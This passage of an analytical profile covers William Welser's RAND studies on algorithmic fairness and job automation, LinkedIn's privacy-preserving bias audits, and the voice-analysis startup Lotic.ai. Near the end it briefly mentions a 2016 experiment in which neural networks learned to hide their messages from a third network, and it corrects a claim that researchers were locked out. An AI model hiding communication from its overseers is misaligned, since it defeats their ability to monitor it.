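Part of Welser's question has a statistical answer. Suppose a tenth of pupils belong to a minority and the software recommends about half of all pupils for an advanced course. With 300 users, only 30 would be in the minority, and a gap in recommendation rates of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be chance. With 100,000 users, an auditor could detect a gap of about one point. Early tests would miss all but the largest disparities, but waiting for a clear result would expose many more children to a faulty product. This is a reason to test early and repeat the test as the product spreads.

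The case for restraint was stronger in 2017, when researchers had only just started to work out what a fairness test should measure. But it was never as strong as the report implies, because a company that profits from a bias has little reason to look for it voluntarily. One of the report's own examples is SABRE, an early flight-booking system that always put flights by its sponsor, American Airlines, on the first page, even when rivals had cheaper or more direct ones. American made the system more transparent only after antitrust proceedings.

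By 2026 a large company could audit its systems routinely, but the practice still depended heavily on the company's own choices. Osoba had moved to LinkedIn, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests its ranking systems for racial disparities. The main obstacle was that only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race or ethnicity, so the company uses surname and location to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group. A member with a 70 percent probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's average, and nobody receives a single racial label.

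One team at LinkedIn holds these estimates and another holds the ranking results. The teams combine the two sets of data through secure two-party computation, which is related to the method Welser and his colleagues had proposed for satellites, and decrypt only the totals. LinkedIn thus uses inference from proxies, which Osoba and Welser had warned about in 2017, as a tool for detecting bias.

LinkedIn's system is good evidence that audits can work at scale without exposing personal data, but weaker evidence that voluntary audits are enough, because LinkedIn decides what to measure. Its default standard for systems that allocate scarce opportunities is predictive parity, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues define as similar scores for equally qualified people in every group. They admit that this standard may preserve existing inequalities, which they leave to other changes in the product.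 Northpointe defended COMPAS using a similar standard, so a system could meet LinkedIn's standard and still have the unequal error rates that ProPublica criticized.

### Predicting which jobs AI would take over

Welser and Osoba's other 2017 study, *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work*, appeared on 6 December (RAND, 2017). This time they based their findings on a structured exercise among RAND colleagues. Such an exercise can identify risks that nobody has measured yet, which a literature review cannot easily do. But the participants shared an employer and probably many assumptions, so their agreement on a risk is weak evidence of how likely it is.

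The most testable part of the study is a framework for predicting which occupations AI would automate. It uses an occupation's "chaos", roughly how disorderly and unpredictable the work is, and its response time, or how quickly the worker has to react. Routine work should be easier to automate than work that is different every day.

That intuition has held up only partly. By 2026 AI was doing a lot of programming and mathematical research, and neither is routine. In both fields a machine can often check the result, by running the program or verifying the proof step by step, so an AI system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. How easy work is to check now seems at least as good a guide to whether AI can do it as how orderly the work is, and a chaotic occupation may contain many tasks that are easy to check.

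Response time is hard to use on its own, because automation has advanced both in tasks that need very fast responses and in tasks that allow plenty of time. Computers took over much of financial trading partly because they react faster than any person, and *An Intelligence in Our Image* cites the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of the danger. Programming and mathematics usually allow hours or days, which gives an AI system time to make many attempts.

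The framework also treats machines as taking over whole occupations, whereas AI has often taken over only some of a worker's tasks. LinkedIn's AI, for instance, searches for candidates and ranks them, but in the hiring example that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues give, the recruiter still makes the decision. A single score for the recruiter's occupation would average over both kinds of work and would probably be wrong about each.

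## Lotic.ai and the analysis of spoken stories

At RAND, Welser had studied what can go wrong when organisations use data to make decisions about people. At Lotic.ai, he wants people to learn from data about themselves. Nearly all the evidence about Lotic.ai comes from the company's website and Welser's interviews, so it is weaker than the evidence about his RAND work.

### From a theme park to spoken stories

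Welser's starting point, he told The CEO Magazine, is that technology companies have turned people into objects and make money from them. He wondered what would happen if individuals had the same tools as Facebook, Google and Amazon. In ecology, "lotic" describes habitats of moving water, such as rivers. Welser compares social and technological change to moving water on which most people travel in ferries captained by the big technology firms, and he wants them to learn to steer for themselves.

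His interest in stories began at RAND, where he met psychologists, anthropologists and ethnographers. In 2025 he told the podcaster C. Derick Varn, in *Why Your Stories Matter More Than Technology Ever Will*, that he had hired behavioural scientists before engineers.

He had seen the opposite order fail at ReD. *Below the Surface of the Data Lake* (2018), a case study in the proceedings of the Ethnographic Praxis in Industry Conference, is about a theme park in the United Arab Emirates. An attendee's *Epic 2018 day 3 conference notes* list Welser as an author with Jacob Wachmann, Andreas Juni and Dave Baiocchi. ReD's team began work at the park in summer 2017, before Welser joined the firm, so he probably contributed more to the analysis than to the fieldwork.

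The park was building a database with 250 sources and hired ReD's anthropologists for six weeks to find out what made a good visit. They spent a day or two with each of 12 groups and concluded that visitors mainly wanted to feel closer to the family and friends they had come with. The project's data scientists then tried to build a "bonding index". One component was revenue from group tickets, but almost 96 percent of ticket purchases were for groups. Another was the number of guests on competitive rides, but few people avoided those rides even when the competition spoiled their day together. The database covered sales and operations and had no information on who was visiting with whom. The case study recommends that companies work out what they need to know before deciding what data to collect.

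Lotic.ai followed that advice by starting with behavioural scientists. But the bonding index also shows how easily people mistake what a system can record for what they want to know, and a company that infers motives from voices could make the same mistake.

### How the product works

Users answer a prompt aloud, usually for two or three minutes, according to Lotic's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They can record through an app or a link in a text message. Welser recommended spending three to ten minutes a day, enough for one or two stories and some explanatory material, but no more, because he does not want people to scroll endlessly. In 2025 Lotic also promoted two small recording devices, the Locke and the Locke Pro, on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo.

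Welser prefers speech to writing because a writer can redraft a message a hundred times, whereas a speaker can't delete what they have said and can only add to it. In another 2025 podcast, Stories and Strategies' *AI that Maps the Mind*, he said that fitness trackers record what a body is doing but not why, and he thinks stories supply the reason.

The software looks for patterns in how fast people speak, their inflection, the words they use together and the topics they group. Welser believes these patterns reveal motives people are unaware of. The "Wisdom Engine," as Startup Stories from the Treehouse's *The Paradox of AI* calls it, then turns the analysis into personal insights. In one of Welser's examples, a person might discover that they care about choosing their children's school, but not much about the unlimited gun rights they thought they supported.

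Welser calls the technology "artificial relational intelligence". A user who says something hurtful to it has to repair the relationship and can't just delete the exchange. Doug Downs, a co-host of Stories and Strategies, tried the free version for a week and found that its prompts validated his answers and then probed further, much as a therapist would.

The company says it encrypts recordings in transit and in storage, only the user holds the key, and users decide what to share and with whom. Welser says he can't see anyone's data. But ordinary software cannot analyse an encrypted recording, so Lotic.ai presumably has to decrypt it somewhere. If that happens on a server, the company or an intruder could in principle access the recording then. Cryptographic methods like those Welser worked on for satellites can avoid this exposure, but they are slow. The company does not explain which approach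 it uses.

It is also unclear how deletion works. Welser says that each user's data is on a personal blockchain, which makes it immutable, yet Lotic promises that users can delete it. Both could be true if the blockchain holds only a digital fingerprint of each recording, or if "deleting" means destroying the encryption key.

### Partners, funding and launch

Jonathan Cohen, the other founder, shares Welser's conviction that speech is the most powerful source of data about a person. Cohen's role in the company is unclear, and Welser did not mention him in either of the two 2025 podcasts. By early 2024 the staff included clinical psychologists, data scientists and a specialist in brain plasticity. Welser said the algorithms needed psychologists as well as engineers because part of the work is interpretation. *When Science Meets Engineering and Art* also lists film-making and healthcare accessibility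 among the leaders' backgrounds.

Welser told Stories and Strategies that the University of Pennsylvania, Princeton and Johns Hopkins had checked the company's work but not helped to build it. He gave Varn a slightly different account, saying that before hiring engineers he had worked with behavioural scientists at universities such as Pennsylvania to learn how to represent motives in an algorithm. He named no researcher or publication in either interview.

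Lotic.ai first tried the product with charities. It worked with This Is About Humanity, which supports separated families on the US–Mexico border, and SolidarityNow in Greece. With the Vela Foundation in Cyprus, it collected stories from Ukrainian refugees and used them to judge where the policies of the UN agencies UNICEF and UNHCR had succeeded or fallen short. Lotic's *Our Mission* credits RAND with transcribing, translating and analysing stories from such groups before Lotic gave the results to aid agencies.

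This may be the most useful thing the company has done, since refugees who speak freely can raise problems that a questionnaire would miss. But no available source gives the findings or shows that an agency changed a policy. The arrangement was also less private than the one the company offers individuals, because RAND processed the stories.

Lotic.ai worked with the HUBB Arts & Trauma Center in Newark, New Jersey, on ways to improve local policy by collecting residents' experiences. The Nation's *The Future of Public Safety Is Here in Newark* describes the centre as a place in a public housing project where young people can see counsellors and take part in creative programmes.

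In early 2024 Welser said that committed investors had allowed the company to stay out of public view for almost four years, and that he planned a broad launch later that year. By 2025 anyone could open a free account on what he called a demonstration system. He said that companies, municipalities and large non-profits were using other versions. The investors' names and the amounts they invested do not appear to be public. No available source from 2026 shows how many people use the product or whether buyers received the recording devices.

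### What a voice can reveal

A voice carries some information about emotion, and software can detect some of it. But researchers usually train the software on clips that listeners have labelled as angry, sad and so on, so it learns how a voice sounds to other people, which may not be how the speaker feels. Even a perfect score would only mean that the software's labels matched the listeners' labels.

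Software is still far from perfect at recognizing emotion in everyday speech. In a 2025 competition at Interspeech, a conference on speech technology, teams had to sort clips from real podcasts into eight emotional categories. The leading systems scored only a little over 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better, and Lotic.ai has the advantage of working with longer stories and comparing users with their own earlier recordings. If someone speaks faster than usual whenever they mention their job, the software can probably detect that reliably. It's much harder to know whether they are angry, enthusiastic or just in a hurry. Subconscious motives are harder still to identify, because there is no agreed record of them to check an answer against.

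Lotic.ai does not appear to have published a validation study or a bias audit. The closest substitutes are Welser's statement that universities checked the work and his reports of users who changed careers or repaired their marriages. Since he can't see users' data, he presumably learned of these cases from people who chose to tell him, and those who gained nothing had less reason to contact him.

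Welser also told Varn that people can make better sense of their lives by speaking honestly to a mirror or a trusted friend, or by keeping a journal. If so, much of the benefit may come from telling the story, and the software's analysis may add little. A fair trial would compare users who receive the software's insights with others who record similar stories but receive none.

A bias audit matters most for the refugees. Inflection differs between languages, and translation changes which words appear together. If the software was trained mostly on American English, it might classify a Ukrainian speaker's normal intonation as distress. The company could test this with paid volunteers from several language groups and still keep its promise of privacy to users.

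### Targeted offers and the workforce "pulse"

Welser told The CEO Magazine that the company would be able to rate how well people know themselves, for example as eight out of ten on emotions or career. Users could choose whether to share their data. He said companies that aimed their products at people with high self-knowledge could cut the cost of winning a customer to almost nothing.

Some users might welcome this, since people who know what they want may prefer a few relevant offers to constant advertising. But companies would again be paying to reach people sorted by software, which is close to what Welser objects to. He told Varn that personalisation should improve people's lives, not sell them something new. Users would also be less free to keep their scores private if high scorers got better offers, because privacy would then cost them money. And users would have a reason to tell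 stories that raised their scores, so the plan could turn storytelling into a performance, as Welser complains modern media have done.

He may have dropped the idea. In 2025 he described a different business model, in which an organisation pays a monthly fee per person and receives a statistical "pulse" of its workforce without seeing anyone's stories. He had earlier suggested that happier employees could save a company unexpected insurance costs.

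Averages can still expose individuals. Suppose a team of ten has an average stress score of 5.0, and the average falls to 4.6 when one person leaves. If nobody else's score changed, the total dropped from 50 to 41.4, so the person who left scored 8.6. Lotic.ai could prevent this by refusing to report on small groups or by adding random noise to the figures, but Welser has not explained how his statistical tools address the problem.

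In the European Union the employer's version may be illegal. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators doubted the science and noted that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice, so it probably applies to Lotic.ai's analysis of speed and inflection but not to an analysis of the transcript alone. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the medical exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing.

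Lotic.ai could argue that employers see only group figures and that employees take part voluntarily, but both defences look weak, because the software still has to infer each person's emotions to calculate an average and the ban makes no exception for consent. An employer that paid for a private service and received no data would have a better case. The company does not appear to have commented on the Act, and there is no evidence that it has sold the product to a European employer.

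### Welser's views on AI in 2025

Welser regards AI as a tool and is more afraid of the people who set its goals. He told Varn that a company that rewards a system only for clicks will get clicks at the expense of everything else, and that designers who know little about women's health can build something that fails half the population. He said that people could still stop AI if they wanted to. He acknowledged many reasons why they had not, but did not discuss them. One is surely competition, since a company or country that stops alone may fall behind.

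One of his examples is doubtful. He said that in about 2016 or 2017, some professors asked an AI to make an impenetrable system and were then locked out of it, and he invited listeners to check the story. He may have been thinking of a 2016 Google experiment in which two neural networks learned to exchange messages that a third could not read, but the researchers in that experiment were not locked out.

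Welser's remedy is policy made by legislators who keep up with the technology. He wants labels like those on food, so that a caller to a help centre knows when an artificial agent is answering. The EU AI Act already requires this disclosure in most cases. He also wants companies to disclose how much AI costs and how much energy it uses. In 2017 Welser and Osoba had called for regulatory restraint, so he had come to favour firmer regulation, although labelling is a much lighter requirement than compulsory testing for bias.

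Welser has less confidence in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a substitute for human judgement. He describes a progression from raw data to information, then to intelligence, which puts information in context, and then to wisdom, which is knowing how to act on it. He told Varn that the models stop at intelligence because a person still has to act. By late 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks with little supervision, so the ability to act no longer clearly separates people from AI. The ability to decide which actions are worth taking may still separate them. If so, the name "Wisdom Engine" doesn't fit the software well, because it leaves that decision to the user.

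He told Stories and Strategies that he was weaning himself off these models because he had watched a friend become unable to answer a question without ChatGPT within months. One friend is not much evidence, but the worry fits his view that people need some friction to learn. He also said, incorrectly, that everything typed into ChatGPT becomes "open source". OpenAI receives the text and may train its models on it, depending on the user's settings, but does not release it to the public.

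In *The Story Economy*, Welser (2025) turned his ideas about personal data into an economic programme. Kirkus Reviews describes the book's proposal as a marketplace in which people use their authentic stories as currency. The reviewer found Welser's criticism of technology convincing but thought the promise to "rearrange capitalism" might be too ambitious.

The sums support that doubt. On Stories and Strategies, Welser asked listeners to imagine that their data was worth $10,000 a month to Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. Even if it had only two billion users, that would be about $200 per person for the whole year, before costs. Intimate stories might fetch more than search histories, but only if someone wanted to buy them. Welser gave Varn a more realistic example, saying that if Google told him it earned $100 from his use of Gmail, he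 might pay $150 to keep his data private.
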